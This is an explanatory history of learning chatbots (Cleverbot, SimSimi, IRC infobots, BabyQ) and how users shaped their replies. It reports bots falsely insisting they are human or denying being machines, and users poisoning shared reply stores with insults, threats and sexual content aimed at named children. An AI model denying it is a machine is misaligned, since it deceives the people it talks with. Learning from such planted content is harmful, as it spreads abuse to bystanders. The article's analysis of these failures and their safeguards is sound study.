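Visitor figures give a rough estimate of how often the bot would contradict itself. In 2015, according to Existor, 55% of visitors to its sites were female and 45% male. If the bot twice answered a question about its sex with lines from two unrelated visitors who had told the truth, the answers would disagree with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or just under 50%. Two unrelated answers about a name or home town would nearly always disagree, because there are many more possible answers. Matching the whole conversation should have reduced contradictions,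 because once the bot had said it was female, past conversations containing a similar line became better matches, but it did not prevent them in the Norwegian banker's case.

Some users called Jabberwacky a liar when it contradicted itself. De Angeli and Carpenter counted the word "liar" 22 times in conversations from one day in November 2004, mostly where the bot had told the same person different things at different moments. They remark that the word implies an intention to deceive. The bot had no such intention, and each of its statements may have been honest when a person first typed it.

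Reusing earlier users' lines also caused changes of topic, because a retrieved line continues the conversation it came from, which may have been about something else. In one 2008 round, Jabberwacky said that it made software, with a misspelling presumably left by the user who first typed the line. When the judge asked what sort, it replied with a remark about whether a taco is a soup. A moment later it accused her of having claimed a username that must have belonged to somebody in an earlier chat.

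Jabberwacky copied some of its abruptness from its users. People get bored with a chatbot, change the subject on every line and announce that they are leaving. Jabberwacky did the same, and De Angeli and Carpenter list its attempts to end conversations among its habits.

### Changing language

The program compared characters and had no built-in knowledge of any language, so people could teach it a new one by typing in it. For the same reason, it could reply in a different language from the one the user was writing in.

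De Angeli and Carpenter selected 146 conversations from one day in November 2004 and found that ten took place mainly in a language other than English. All ten began in English. The user switched languages first in eight of them, and Jabberwacky did in the other two. Two cases are too few to estimate how often the bot switched first, and the count excludes conversations in which it printed a single line in another language and then returned to English.

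In Vice's *Why We Love Breaking AI Bots*, Cleverbot switched to French for one line. The writer asked what ridiculous data bank it had pulled some information from, and it replied "Mon pull ?", French for "My sweater?" The obvious explanation is that the string comparison matched the English verb "pull" with the French noun, which is spelt the same way. A French speaker had probably typed the line after the bot mentioned a sweater.

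The best evidence that users changed what Cleverbot could say also concerns language. Until late 2014 the program did not fully support UTF-8, the standard way of encoding the world's alphabets. After Existor fixed this, Cleverbot learned Greek virtually from scratch, and by October 2015 its active data set contained nearly 40,000 rows in the Greek alphabet. Existor had imported Russian, Japanese and Korean conversations from separate versions of the bot, but it had no such stock of Greek, so the Greek came from users. These rows were a negligible part of the whole data set, but they amounted to drift, within about a year, in an area where the bot had previously had almost no data.

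### A neural network trained on the same conversations

In 2015 Existor began training a recurrent neural network on Cleverbot's conversations. This kind of program reads text in order and adjusts a large set of numbers until it predicts each next word well. It then writes replies word by word instead of looking up stored lines. Existor used ready-made software and a small network, with a single hidden layer of 256 units and a vocabulary of around 200,000 words. The training text was 7.5 million rows of English, with each conversation as one sequence and markers between the lines.

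A tester told the network that it was not real, and it answered "yes i am." The tester then typed "you are a rnn" (a recurrent neural network), and it answered "no i'm not."

Existor also published the network's four highest-scoring replies at that point. If the scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, as is usual, "no i'm not" had a probability of about 12%, "my name is cleverbot" 4%, "i don't think so" 2% and "you are very clever" 1%. Two of the four are denials. The last is clearly something people type to Cleverbot, so this network too had learned to reply with lines that users had addressed to the bot.

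This is only one conversation, which Existor chose to publish, and the company did not count how often the network denied being a machine. "No I'm not" would also suit almost any sentence beginning "you are a". Few of Cleverbot's visitors can have called it an RNN, so the network had more likely learned that people contradict such sentences than anything about machines. But that habit, learned from the conversations, is enough to produce a false denial. Retrieval cannot have caused the denial, because the network did not retrieve its replies.

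Existor had considered two ways of training on its data. The model could imitate only the users' lines, with the bot's lines as context, or it could imitate both sides. Imitating both sides doubled the amount of text and was easier, and Existor used this method for most of its experiments. The choice matters for coherence, since the bot's lines were often out of place. Imitating only the users would still have taught the model to deny being a robot, because people correctly answer "no I'm not" when a bot calls them robots.

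### How good a mirror

De Angeli and Carpenter call Jabberwacky "essentially a mirror of its audience". That description explains much of what the bot said, including its claims to be human, but the bot did not reflect its users accurately.

Filtering made the bot's replies a misleading sample of what users said. Carpenter's site once described Jabberwacky as using "only learnt material" with "no hard-coded rules", according to the blog post *Jabberwacky*. That may have been true of how it composed replies, but by the time of De Angeli and Carpenter's paper, he had filtered out most of the users' bad language. The same paper reports plenty of abuse from users, so the bot's replies made them seem much politer than they were. Existor's later rules also selected for longer and less repetitive lines, which made the active data set wordier than what users typed.

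Talkative people also had more influence on the bots' replies than people who typed hello and left. Existor's sites had 69.1 million sessions in a year and 2.04 billion page views and interactions. About 2.8 million conversations reached 100 interactions, 475,000 reached 200 and 67,000 reached 400. These conversations contained at least 340 million interactions, so about 4% of the sessions produced at least a sixth of the material.

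The matching then determined which earlier users' lines each person saw. Carpenter told Radiolab that Cleverbot "reflects the person that it's speaking to" and becomes somewhat like that person. A user who typed about religion got lines from people who had been arguing about religion, and a user who flirted got lines from other flirts, as far as the filters allowed. Carpenter's description on Radiolab is in tension with the claim in the 2005 paper. The audience as a whole supplied the lines, but each user's input mostly determined which ones appeared. Two people could therefore get quite different replies from the same stored lines, and a screenshot of a strange Cleverbot conversation partly reflects what that user typed.

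The bot's own lines also influenced what users typed. Cleverbot waited for the user to begin, but Evie and Boibot, two animated characters that Existor ran on the same software, opened with a line chosen at random from a set in about ten languages. On those sites, the user's first words were a reply to a line the operator had supplied. After that, each line the bot printed influenced the user's next reply, which the bot could store. People told Cleverbot that they were not robots because it had asked them, and their answers record how people talk to Cleverbot, which differs from how they talk to their friends.

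A member of a science forum tried to make use of this in the thread *Cleverbot and the Turing test*. The user typed "How many pounds of flax?", let the bot reply, typed something about the distance from the earth to the sun, and got the same question back. The user concluded that Cleverbot had just learned to connect the two lines. It may have, since Existor's imaginary version returns a user's line just as quickly. But the user also said the trick involved repeating an odd line that the bot had produced earlier. If that line was the flax question, it was already stored and the bot did not have to learn it. Either way, when users typed Cleverbot's lines back to it, the program would treat the words as a human's.

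### Songs, memes and Ben

Many people typed the same things to Cleverbot without intending to teach it. Know Your Meme, a website about internet jokes, reports that Cleverbot answered the catchphrase "O RLY" with "ya rly", replied to one Harry Potter spell with another and continued the lyrics of well-known songs. The website gives no logs, but a commenter posted a sample in the MetaFilter thread *If it takes one to know one, where does that leave us?* (2010). When the commenter typed a slightly wrong line of Queen's "Bohemian Rhapsody", Cleverbot answered with the next one, beginning "Scaraboosh scaraboosh!" The spelling suggests that someone had typed the line from memory. The exchange also shows that Cleverbot could continue a lyric even when the user's line was slightly wrong.

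Songs suited the loop well because each line has one natural continuation. Thousands of users would independently give the same answer to the same prompt, and the bot's reply would lead them to type the next line as well.

Evidence that a group deliberately taught Cleverbot something is much weaker. The most widely repeated claim involves *Ben Drowned*, a 2010 internet horror story about a haunted video-game cartridge. WIE ESPRIT's *How The Cleverbot Computer Chats Like A Human* (2022) claims that the story's fans "trained" Cleverbot so well that it mentioned Ben unprompted, confusing other users. It cites no source and includes no dates or conversations.

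In the story, the narrator talks with the ghost through Cleverbot. *Glitch Horror* (Crawford, 2018), a study of the story as fan fiction, describes a file of notes that includes these conversations. Kotaku Australia interviewed the author, Alex Hall, and quotes one chat, dated 9 September 2010, in which the ghost says it enjoys toying with the narrator. The chat is part of a work of fiction, so it is not evidence of what fans later typed, and Kotaku's long account does not mention fans changing the bot's replies.

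The claim is still plausible. Before the story appeared, few people probably had reason to discuss a drowned boy called Ben with a chatbot. Readers who asked Cleverbot whether it was Ben would have added lines about him, even if they didn't mean to teach it anything. The bot could then have printed "Are you Ben?" to somebody who had never heard of the story, and it would have stored that person's puzzled answer too.

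WIE ESPRIT's explanation, that Cleverbot could learn anything if people repeated it enough, is harder to accept. Existor's filters favoured non-repetitive lines, and nobody outside the company knows whether a second copy of a line made it more likely to appear. Dated logs from before and after September 2010 could settle whether the story changed Cleverbot's replies about Ben, but no well-sourced account provides any. There is good evidence that large numbers of users changed Cleverbot's replies by accident, but not that an organised group did so on purpose.

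## SimSimi: replies taught by users

ISMaker, a South Korean software company, launched SimSimi in 2002 as a cheerful yellow ball for people to chat with. Users deliberately taught the bot what to say. According to The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016), they entered its replies by hand, and it did not learn automatically from conversation.

### How one person's reply reached everyone

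Users taught SimSimi by entering a prompt and a reply on a separate screen, and anyone who later typed that prompt might get that reply. When SimSimi had no answer to a message, it asked the user to supply one (Chin, Baek and colleagues, *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, 2025).

SimSimi users wrote both the prompt and the reply, which gave each of them more control than a Cleverbot user had. To plant a remark about a classmate in Cleverbot, someone first had to get the bot to print the classmate's name.

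Suppose a pupil teaches SimSimi to answer "Ida Marlow" with "Ida Marlow keeps a goose in the attic". Ida and her classmates get that reply when they type her name, but Ida can't see which classmate entered it. Another Ida Marlow in another town may get it too, because the program compares text and can't distinguish between people with the same name. Twiss Green, a British school, warned parents about this in its safety note *SimSimi* (2017). The school added that children who don't use the app don't know what it prints about them, so bullies tend to tell them or get a friend to do it.

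*Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* (Song, Hong and colleagues, 2024), written partly by SimSimi staff, puts the size of SimSimi's store at 141.6 million taught pairs. That size would not protect Ida, because the first reply taught for "Ida Marlow" would compete with almost no others, as with rare topics in MegaHAL.

Accounts differ on how the program chose among competing replies. The Next Web wrote that it picked one at random, while Song and colleagues say it selects the most appropriate one by comparing the wording and the context. It may have done both, choosing at random where several pairs matched equally well. If so, and Ida's name had three replies, one of them about the goose, she would have a one in three chance of seeing that reply each time she typed her name. In five tries, her chance of seeing it at least once would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%.

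### Thailand, 2012

SimSimi became a hit in Thailand in early 2012. On 2 February, newspapers reported that a Culture Ministry official, Ladda Thangsupachai, was worried about its swear words. A day later the culture minister, Sukumol Kunplome, complained that people were talking to themselves instead of to friends, and that "normal people don't do that". The Thai journalist Saksith Saiyasombut collected and mocked these statements in *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* (Siam Voices, 2012).

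The bot also often made offensive remarks when users typed certain names, particularly those of politicians, according to The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*. The information minister, Anudith Nakornthap, warned that users who posted libellous remarks online could be prosecuted even if the program had generated them. These users were much easier to find than the people who had taught the bot the remarks.

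Sukumol admitted that the government couldn't screen SimSimi the way it monitored the internet, and mentioned a request for the information ministry to seek the developer's help in removing rude comments. PRI, an American public radio organisation, reported that the developer had agreed to erase a list of Thai curse words. Its writer then tried to provoke the bot by calling it fat, but it replied only with a weeping face. Saiyasombut also wrote on 6 February that the developers had reportedly agreed to remove the offensive words and phrases.

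A word list can filter out swearing, but not a politely worded Thai sentence that calls a named politician a thief. To stop such remarks, the developer would have had to block the politicians' names or delete them one by one. None of these reports mentions either step.

Later accounts say Thailand banned the app altogether. The BBC's 2017 article *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi* states this as fact, while IBTimes UK's *What is SimSimi?* adds the word "reportedly". The claim dates back to at least 7 February 2012, when a telecoms website put it in a headline.

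Thailand very probably did not impose a lasting ban on SimSimi. Thai press reports from the first days of February 2012 describe warnings to users and a request to the developer, and neither British outlet names an authority that issued a ban. In 2016 The Next Web listed Thailand among the countries where SimSimi had millions of users. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* (Chin, Song and colleagues, 2023) analysed Thai users' conversations with the bot from May 2016 to December 2020. The authorities may have blocked the app briefly after 6 February 2012, but there is better evidence that the developer deleted some words and the app stayed available.

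### Boyfriend Maker

Later in 2012, replies taught to SimSimi probably appeared in Boyfriend Maker, a children's game by the Japanese studio 36You. Players dressed a virtual boyfriend, made him cookies and chatted with him. The game was rated 4+ in Apple's App Store. It got a new chat engine in an August update, according to Alexander (2012) in *Hey, lil mama*.

In November a player complained to the games news site PocketGamer.biz about what the boyfriend had typed. According to the site's article *UPDATE: Virtual dating app Boyfriend Maker accused of violent sexual content*, its own tester played for less than a day, and the boyfriend talked about hurting the player through sexual acts and referred to sexual activity with unconscious children. Suggestive questions usually set off such replies, but the tester added in a follow-up opinion piece, *Boyfriend Maker 'sex scandal' proves the App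 Store's gates are wide open*, that innocent and even dull questions could too. Alexander reports that when a friend typed "I stole a car", the boyfriend corrected this to say that a black man had stolen it.

Many players loved the game for these replies and posted screenshots of them. Within days of the first report, the game disappeared from the App Store. Alexander wrote that Apple had removed it, but PocketGamer.biz's *Sexually loaded virtual dating app Boyfriend Maker pulled from App Store* left open whether Apple or 36You had done so. Neither company commented publicly.

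The replies probably came from SimSimi, but the evidence is indirect and 36You never confirmed it. On its store page, 36You blamed a "third-party engine" without naming it. PocketGamer.biz wrote that this "appears to be" SimSimi's API, an interface through which another company's program could send SimSimi a message and get a reply. Alexander relied on that report. SimSimi did have such a service. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) mentions its paid APIs for other bots. That paper is about Microsoft's own chatbot, which SimSimi had partly inspired, and doesn't mention Boyfriend Maker.

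If this is right, 36You added a store of replies to its game, Boyfriend Maker, without having collected or read them. SimSimi's own app had an age rating of 17+ and let users report bad language, but 36You seems to have used the replies without either safeguard. Apple's reviewers could not have checked the replies once and for all, because any SimSimi user could teach a new one after Apple had approved the update. The tester at PocketGamer.biz also thought it might take a good hour for the game's problems to appear.

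PocketGamer.biz also reported a theory that the game was picking up phrases from its own players. That seems less likely, because ordinary chat did not create teaching pairs in SimSimi. Players were more likely reading lines that strangers had taught through SimSimi's app or website.

Boyfriend Maker came back in April 2013 as Boyfriend Plus, with a 12+ rating. Players now had to accept responsibility for the questions they asked, and questions that the game classed as adult drained the boyfriend's energy until the chat ended. Players could also flag a reply to remove it from the game. A brief test for PocketGamer.biz's *With a new age rating, 'sexually explicit' Boyfriend Maker makes App Store* produced only one adult reply, although the game reportedly still used SimSimi's API. The game could evidently filter SimSimi's replies without controlling what people taught the chatbot.

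### Ireland and Northern Ireland, 2017

In March 2017 SimSimi became the most downloaded app in Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*. Pupils typed in their own names and got insults back. Cliona Curley of the charity CyberSafe Ireland explained on the radio that if the bot didn't recognise someone's name, she could teach it any phrase in response, and everybody who mentioned the name would see that phrase.

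Catherine Flanagan, a secondary school teacher in Dublin, told the BBC that the app had taken off within a few days. She said pupils were reading that they were too fat or too ugly, along with very personal things that "they might only know about each other". Her son Jake, 15, said in the BBC's *SimSimi* that the bot at first answered a friend's name with inside jokes, but within a couple of days the friend found something mean every time he looked himself up and "became very down".

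Jake's account is second-hand, but it is better evidence that a chatbot's replies drifted than most screenshots of learning chatbots. SimSimi's replies to one name changed within days, and the boy who typed the name had not told it what to say. The replies included inside jokes about him, which could not have been in SimSimi's starting text.

People who didn't know the target could see these insults too. When a reporter for IBTimes UK typed the name Emily, the bot replied with a sexual insult and added that she "needs to improve her grades big time". A user had presumably written this about a girl at their school.

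Jamie Harrington, one of the campaigners against the app, told the BBC that SimSimi was also gathering information from young people's social media accounts. Neither the company nor the researchers who have worked with it describe this, and it isn't needed to explain the personal details in SimSimi's replies, because the classmates who taught it those replies already knew them.

SimSimi had spread through schools in less than a week. The Journal's *Controversial 'bullying' app SimSimi goes offline in Ireland* quotes a mother who found "vile comments" about her daughter and asked the company to act. She said the company told her this would take 15 days, but offered three other ways to get words deleted if they had become associated with vile language.

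The company was quicker to suspend the bot across Ireland. From 29 March it answered every message from Irish users with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while", though people could still download the app. Harrington said this followed five days of campaigning, a petition with 5,000 signatures, and talks with the online safety teams of Facebook, Google and Twitter. ISMaker did not respond to The Irish Times or the BBC, so it is unclear which of these, if any, persuaded it.

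The suspension did not extend to Northern Ireland. Police officers in County Down tried SimSimi for two minutes and were shocked. They warned parents about "a very abusive computer" and reported the app to the App Store. Jarlath Burns, the principal of St Paul's High School in Bessbrook, asked parents to remove it from their children's phones and urged its makers to suspend it as they had in the Republic. Anti-bullying campaigners wanted it suspended across the United Kingdom, where it was number six in Apple's free app chart and still available a week after the Irish suspension.

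The company may have changed the app in response. In April 2017 Twiss Green listed the reasons a user could give for reporting a reply, and bullying was not one of them. Webwise, an Irish internet-safety service, updated its guide *Explained* after Europe's new data protection law took effect in 2018. According to the guide, users could report a reply as cyberbullying. They could also enter their name in a "Name Protect Tool", which stopped anyone else from teaching SimSimi a reply about that name. Twiss Green doesn't mention this tool. The school may have overlooked both features, but SimSimi more likely added them after the complaints.

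The tool could only help children who knew about SimSimi, installed it and found the right setting before a classmate taught the bot something about them. Webwise doesn't say whether it also deleted replies SimSimi had already learned. It is also hard to see how the tool could work for common first names, since protecting one Emily would have stopped users from teaching the bot about any other Emily.

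### Brazil, 2018

In April 2018 the company suspended SimSimi in Brazil, where the bot was popular with children and people had accused it of sexual language, bullying and death threats. This time the company explained its decision. It called the suspension "inevitable" because, it said, the app had had a significant negative effect on Brazilian society over the previous few days.

The threats suggest that users could teach SimSimi to frighten people they didn't know. A threatening reply to a name would frighten people with that name, but the same reply to "hello" or "where are you?" could frighten anybody. Twiss Green had noticed that many users mischievously taught SimSimi inappropriate answers to innocent questions. The company's current advice to users still explains that the bot can't watch them through the camera, and that somebody taught it sentences like "I'm watching you" to embarrass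 others.

SimSimi later returned to Brazil with less of its earlier crude language. By August 2024 some Brazilian reviewers were complaining on the App Store that the app had become boring without its jokes and swearing. One argued that it wasn't meant for children in the first place. In April 2026 the Brazilian listing had an age rating of 18.

### The company's defence

The company usually answers complaints by saying that users wrote the words. In its 2017 description in the Windows app store, it said the words were "totally taught by users and not intended by the developer" and blamed "some abusers" for the nasty ones. Dodd, in *The digital playground bully*, took this as a sign that the developers recognised how people could misuse the app.

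ISMaker was surely right that users wrote the insults, since the company had no reason to write remarks about the looks of Irish schoolchildren. Liam Hackett of the anti-bullying group Ditch the Label did not dispute this, but he told the BBC that the company had a "duty of care" to suspend the service for all young people. He said that users could enter whatever they liked without repercussions, and that a victim had almost no chance of finding out who had done it.

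Hackett has the better argument about insults aimed at named people. Users wrote the replies, but the company had decided that a personal name could be a prompt and that one person's reply could go to everybody. The Name Protect Tool shows that the program could block lessons about a name. ISMaker could have blocked them for all personal names, or held them back until somebody had checked them. Blocking them would also have blocked the inside jokes that pupils enjoyed at first, and checking replies in 81 languages would have taken a lot of people.

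The company could probably also have done more about the teachers. The app required no account, so they were anonymous to other users, as Newstalk's *SimSimi* (2017) reported, but they were not entirely anonymous to the company. Twiss Green told parents that they could find a list called "Words taught by me" on a child's phone, and the data that SimSimi later gave to researchers included an ID for each user. That would not have identified a bully by name, but it might have been enough to find everything the same person had taught. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2018) presented a chatbot that users taught together, with a method for detecting malicious teachers and using what they had taught to limit the damage from later ones.

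Hackett called the content "predominantly negative, abusive, sexually graphic or violent". If he meant most of what people taught SimSimi, he went too far. Song and colleagues, who also studied 6.25 million ordinary exchanges with the bot, had a separate set of 40,152 English teaching pairs from between 2019 and 2021. Ten users judged whether each text was offensive, in return for credit in the app. About 25% of the texts were offensive by their votes. This figure doesn't directly test Hackett's claim, because the pairs date from at least two years after he spoke, and people who use SimSimi may be harder to offend than a parent or a campaigner.

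Some of the taught replies were kind. Chin, Baek and colleagues used conversations supplied by the company to examine how SimSimi had answered people who wrote that they felt low. They classed 78% of 3,108 replies as therapeutic, mostly because the replies expressed sympathy, showed attention or asked an open question. A user who typed "I'm sad" could get sympathy that a stranger had taught SimSimi, just as a pupil could get a stranger's insult. But one reviewer quoted by IBTimes UK wrote that SimSimi had told them to kill themselves.

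In Boyfriend Maker's case, another company also disclaimed responsibility. 36You stated on the app's store page that the engine's provider was solely responsible for the replies. If that provider was SimSimi, it in turn held its users responsible, and players had no way to identify them.

### SimSimi today

SimSimi is still running. In its mid-2026 App Store listing, its operator, SimSimi Inc., says that tens of millions of people have manually taught the bot every word of its replies. The original bot is now called "Everyone's SimSimi", and anyone can teach it pairs of questions and answers, as they could in 2002. Users can report any reply, and the company promises to act against the account that created it. The company also keeps out the age groups most at risk because, it admits, "perfect safety cannot be guaranteed".

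The app also offers "Personal SimSimi", a bot that belongs to a single user. Its owner can set it to chat automatically or, as the company acknowledges, type its messages by hand. A SimSimi user who suspects that a human is secretly typing may therefore be right, unlike the Cleverbot users who suspected the same. One reviewer describes a bot that gave a name that kept changing, insisted it was a real person, told her to follow its Instagram account and asked where she lived. Its replies may have been lines taught by several strangers, which would explain the changing name, or the owner of a Personal SimSimi may have been typing them.

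## Learning bots in chat rooms and instant messengers

MegaHAL, Cleverbot and SimSimi each answered one person at a time, but a learning chatbot on Internet Relay Chat (IRC) could join a whole room. Jarkko Oikarinen wrote IRC, a system for typed group conversation, in Finland in 1988. IRC rooms are called channels, and whoever creates a channel becomes its operator, with powers such as throwing other users out. A bot connected under a nickname, as a person would, and then received every line that anyone typed in the channel.

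People could therefore teach the bot while talking to each other. The manual for an IRC version of MegaHAL, MetaCPAN's *POE::Component::IRC::Plugin::MegaHAL*, gives an example in which one user greets the room with "oh hi there" and another user replies. When the first user then says hi to the bot, it prints "oh hi there".

A channel also had far fewer people than a popular website. *Community Bots*, a chapter of Paul Mutton's handbook *IRC Hacks* (2004), describes each channel as a community in which "everybody knows one another". If twenty regulars had contributed equally to the chat stored by *Hailo*, a rewrite of MegaHAL, each would have supplied 5% of it. That is a far larger share than any one user had of Cleverbot's active data set.

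Everyone in the channel saw what the bot printed, including the person whose words it had reused. Hailo's programmers also posted their own bot's best lines on Twitter.

### Text generators

MegaHAL reached IRC in several forms. Hutchens and Toledano's *MegaHAL module for eggdrop* added it to Eggdrop, a popular bot that operators used to protect their channels. Mutton wrote a basic version in Java, and his page *JMegaHal Package* includes a conversation with it. He had given it about 12,000 words of his thesis on drawing graphs. When he asked whether graphs had many straight lines, it answered that "we typically use more than simple straight lines in graphs", with a "we" that presumably came from the thesis.

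PyBorg was another common choice. PHPBorg, a version in another programming language, stored each line from the channel and recorded which lines each word appeared in. To reply, it took a word from the latest message and built a sentence from what people had previously typed around it. SeeBorg, a PyBorg clone, used a Markov model. OSDN's software directory listing, *SeeBorg*, describes the bot's output as usually making little sense but "sometimes very hilarious".

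A chatbot on a website answers every message, which would be unbearable in a busy channel. Morton and Dailly's *PyBorg* manual describes a reply rate, the probability that the bot would answer any given message. At a rate of 2%, a channel with 1,000 lines a day would get about 20 replies, though the bot could learn from every line. PHPBorg's page advised owners to turn the rate down at first, while the bot collected text in an active channel.

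### Fact bots

Kevin Lenzo, a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon University, launched the first infobots in June 1995 because people in #macintosh, a channel about Apple computers, kept asking the same questions. Lenzo explains in *Infobots and Purl* (1998) that an infobot looked for statements of the form "X is Y" and stored Y under X in an entry called a factoid. When somebody later asked "where is X?" or "does anyone know where X is?", the program removed question words, polite phrases and any "a" or "the", then looked up what remained.

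The infobot purl could learn statements that weren't useful facts. In Lenzo's example, a user types "i am not very happy" and then "me?", and purl answers "you are, like, not very happy".

Purl, which served a channel for Perl programmers, learned from almost any statement containing a form of "to be". Another of Lenzo's bots, url, learned only from statements that included a web address. The first infobots had no such restriction, and their frivolous replies quickly annoyed people. Over about 24 hours in May 1998, purl recorded 327 changes to its store and 263 questions, while url recorded 45 changes and 509 questions.

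An infobot did not normally replace a definition it already had. After one user had explained what the Perl function "bless" did, another user's remark that "bless is cool" had no effect. But anyone could type "no, purl, X is Y" to overwrite an entry, or "X is also Y" to extend it. Even on a common topic, one message could therefore change the answer everybody got, and another could change it back, whereas MegaHAL would have needed many messages.

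The webcomic xkcd had a fact bot, Bucket, in its IRC channel. Bucket learned only from messages that began with its name, but according to xkcd's instructions, users could still easily create factoids by accident. Users could also tell Bucket to save a line that someone else had just typed, and Bucket would later print it with that person's nickname.

Requiring people to address the bot prevented much accidental learning, but it also made the bot less useful. When one #macintosh user proposed that url should answer only when addressed, another objected that half its usefulness was in helping people who didn't know they had to address it. A later infobot module, documented in Ubuntu's *Bot::BasicBot::Pluggable::Module::Infobot*, by default learned and answered only when someone addressed the bot.

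### What went wrong

Most of the evidence about failures comes from manuals and change logs, which show what programmers tried to prevent but seldom record how often it happened. Lenzo's article is more direct evidence because he ran the bots himself. He reports that vandals sometimes replaced useful entries with "Microsoft sucks" or "Apple sucks", and that people in the channel quickly repaired them because everyone could see the damage. Another user repeatedly called up entries with a command that displayed one at random, and told the bot to forget each one. Lenzo reversed the changes from his logs and called the experience "unpleasant".

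Most of the play was friendlier. Users kept adding to purl's definition of itself until it included "a bit shy", "a sweater" and "a really really cool bot". When somebody typed that purl was "a commie pinko sympathizer", the bot objected by reciting the whole list. A newcomer could trigger this private joke without knowing its history.

One version of infobot also exposed private messages. Its "seen" command showed anyone who asked what a person had last typed, and according to the change log, version 0.43.3 included messages sent privately. The programmers fixed this in the next version and hoped the fault had harmed few people, since the faulty version had been available for only a few hours.

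The clearest evidence of planted insults comes from the rules of CTWUG, a South African wireless users' group that ran a copy of Bucket. Its manual, *Bucket*, forbids members to use the bot as a "surrogate asshole" by teaching it abuse about other people. The operators threatened to punish offenders and asked members to report them. The target of an abusive factoid could edit it if the operators had not yet dealt with it. The rules contain no dates or examples, but they are specific enough that the operators had probably seen this happen.

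Bucket could print such a line unprompted, because it filled long silences with random factoids or jokes from websites. One setting also gave it a 1% chance of replacing "ex" with "sex", so a rude reply might have come from the program rather than from a user.

### The operators' controls

The text generators and fact bots had many of the controls that larger services later needed. These controls could be quite simple because the operators were usually in the chat room when something went wrong.

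Limnoria, another IRC bot, let users lock a factoid so that nobody could add to it or remove it. The table shows how some of the programs handled common problems.

| What the operator wanted | PyBorg | Bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Remove learned text | "unlearn" a word | "forget" or "delete" a factoid |
| Reverse the latest change | no command listed | "undo last" |
| Prevent changes | switch learning off | "protect" a factoid |
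| Make the bot quiet | "shutup", or a lower reply rate | "shut up" |
| Block a user | "ignore" | "ignore" |

A silenced bot could keep learning. PyBorg's "shutup" command stopped it from talking, but a separate switch controlled learning. If an operator silenced the bot during an argument and left learning on, it could repeat the insults when it was allowed to talk again the next day.

PyBorg's "unlearn" command worked on words, so an operator who wanted to remove one person's contributions had to know which words to look for. Infobot's logs recorded who had made each change, and by June 1999 it included a script that used them to reverse all the changes made under one nickname. Lenzo had needed such a script after the attack on his bot. MegaHAL could not support one because its tables did not record who had contributed what.

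Blocking a user had different effects in different bots. PyBorg had a setting that let it answer people on its ignore list, which suggests that the list was partly meant to stop it learning from them. SeeBorg's successor, Markovsky, ignored all input from listed nicknames, according to mauvehead (2009), who maintained it. MetaCPAN's MegaHAL plugin limited each user to one reply a minute by default, to stop people from flooding the channel by repeatedly provoking the bot.

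Lenzo gave all users equal power. Anyone could even order his bots to leave a channel, as long as they did it in public. According to Infobot's later guide, only users the owner has approved can use the "ignore" command. In Bucket, ordinary users could undo the last change only if they had made it, while operators could undo anyone's.

Not every bot had these protections. PPF's *JMegaHal AI*, a plugin based on Mutton's program, had no settings and only one command, which saved what the bot had learned.

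### Two bots in one room

In 2000, JonahC announced a programming challenge in *Artificial Intelligence IRC Bots?*, in the hope that bots would eventually talk to each other as if they were human. A reader joked that two of these bots would ask each other the same questions forever.

The risk depends on how often they reply. Suppose two text generators each answer a share p of all the lines they receive, whether from a person or from the other bot. Let x be the average number of lines each bot prints for every line a person types. Each bot can answer the person's line and the other bot's x lines, so

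x = p(1 + x), and therefore x = p/(1 − p)

| Reply rate | Lines from both bots per human line | Share of each bot's new text that comes from the other bot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 18 | 90% |
| 100% | no limit | nearly all |

The last column equals the reply rate if both bots learn from everything they receive. So even bots that talk too little to annoy anyone can get a noticeable part of their text from each other.

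An IRC bot does not normally receive its own lines, so a text generator alone in a channel won't learn its own mistakes unless people repeat them. Two bots in the same channel, however, can learn each other's mistakes. Suppose people have typed "feed the cat" and "the cat scan was clear", and the first bot joins them into "feed the cat scan". The second bot stores that phrase and later prints it, and the first bot then learns it as if a person had typed it. Each repetition makes the phrase more common in both bots' tables, even though no person used it. The bots add no new information about cats or scans, which can come only from people.

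Fact bots could learn from each other more directly, since an infobot's answer often had the form "X is Y", which another infobot could store. Infobot's change log lists rules for learning from other bots and for conversations between "friendly bots". The programmers also stopped infobots from objecting to every statement that contradicted an entry, partly because several infobots might be in the same channel. Some communities wanted this exchange, and *Network Bots*, another chapter of *IRC Hacks*, says that a separate bot could connect infobots so that communities could share their factoids. This sharing could also spread a false entry to a channel where nobody had typed it.

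IRC already had a partial remedy for bots answering each other in loops. Bots were supposed to send their lines as "notices", which other programs should not answer automatically. The MetaCPAN plugin sent notices by default and ignored any it received, so two copies of it would not talk to each other. It could also ignore particular nicknames, such as purl, the example in its manual. CTWUG told members not to try to make Bucket set off another bot, because someone would have to clean up the mess. These precautions suggest that loops were a familiar nuisance, though the manuals do not describe a particular one.

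### BabyQ and XiaoBing

In March 2017 the Chinese company Tencent added two chatbots to QQ, its instant messenger, according to the BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* (2017). The Beijing firm Turing Robot made BabyQ, a penguin character, and Microsoft made XiaoBing, a girl character whose name is the Chinese name of XiaoIce. Tencent withdrew both that summer after users posted political remarks that they attributed to the bots.

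Reuters' *Chinese chatbots re-educated to answer sensitive questions about the country* (2017) describes posts in which BabyQ answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party, and XiaoBing said its dream was to go to America. In another exchange, which Reuters could not verify, a user typed "Long live the Communist Party!" and the bot asked whether such a corrupt and useless system could live long. Tencent confirmed the bots' withdrawal but would not explain it.

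None of these reports traces the remarks to lines that users had taught the bots. BabyQ's "no" is particularly weak evidence of learning, because a program could give that answer to almost any question beginning "do you love". In *My China Dream is moving to the United States*, a Turing Robot representative told This Week in Asia that the company had filtered sensitive words since launching its chatbots and treated all political questions as sensitive. Its list had more than 100,000 words. If the screenshot was genuine, the filter had missed the question or its answer, whether or not users had taught the bot that answer.

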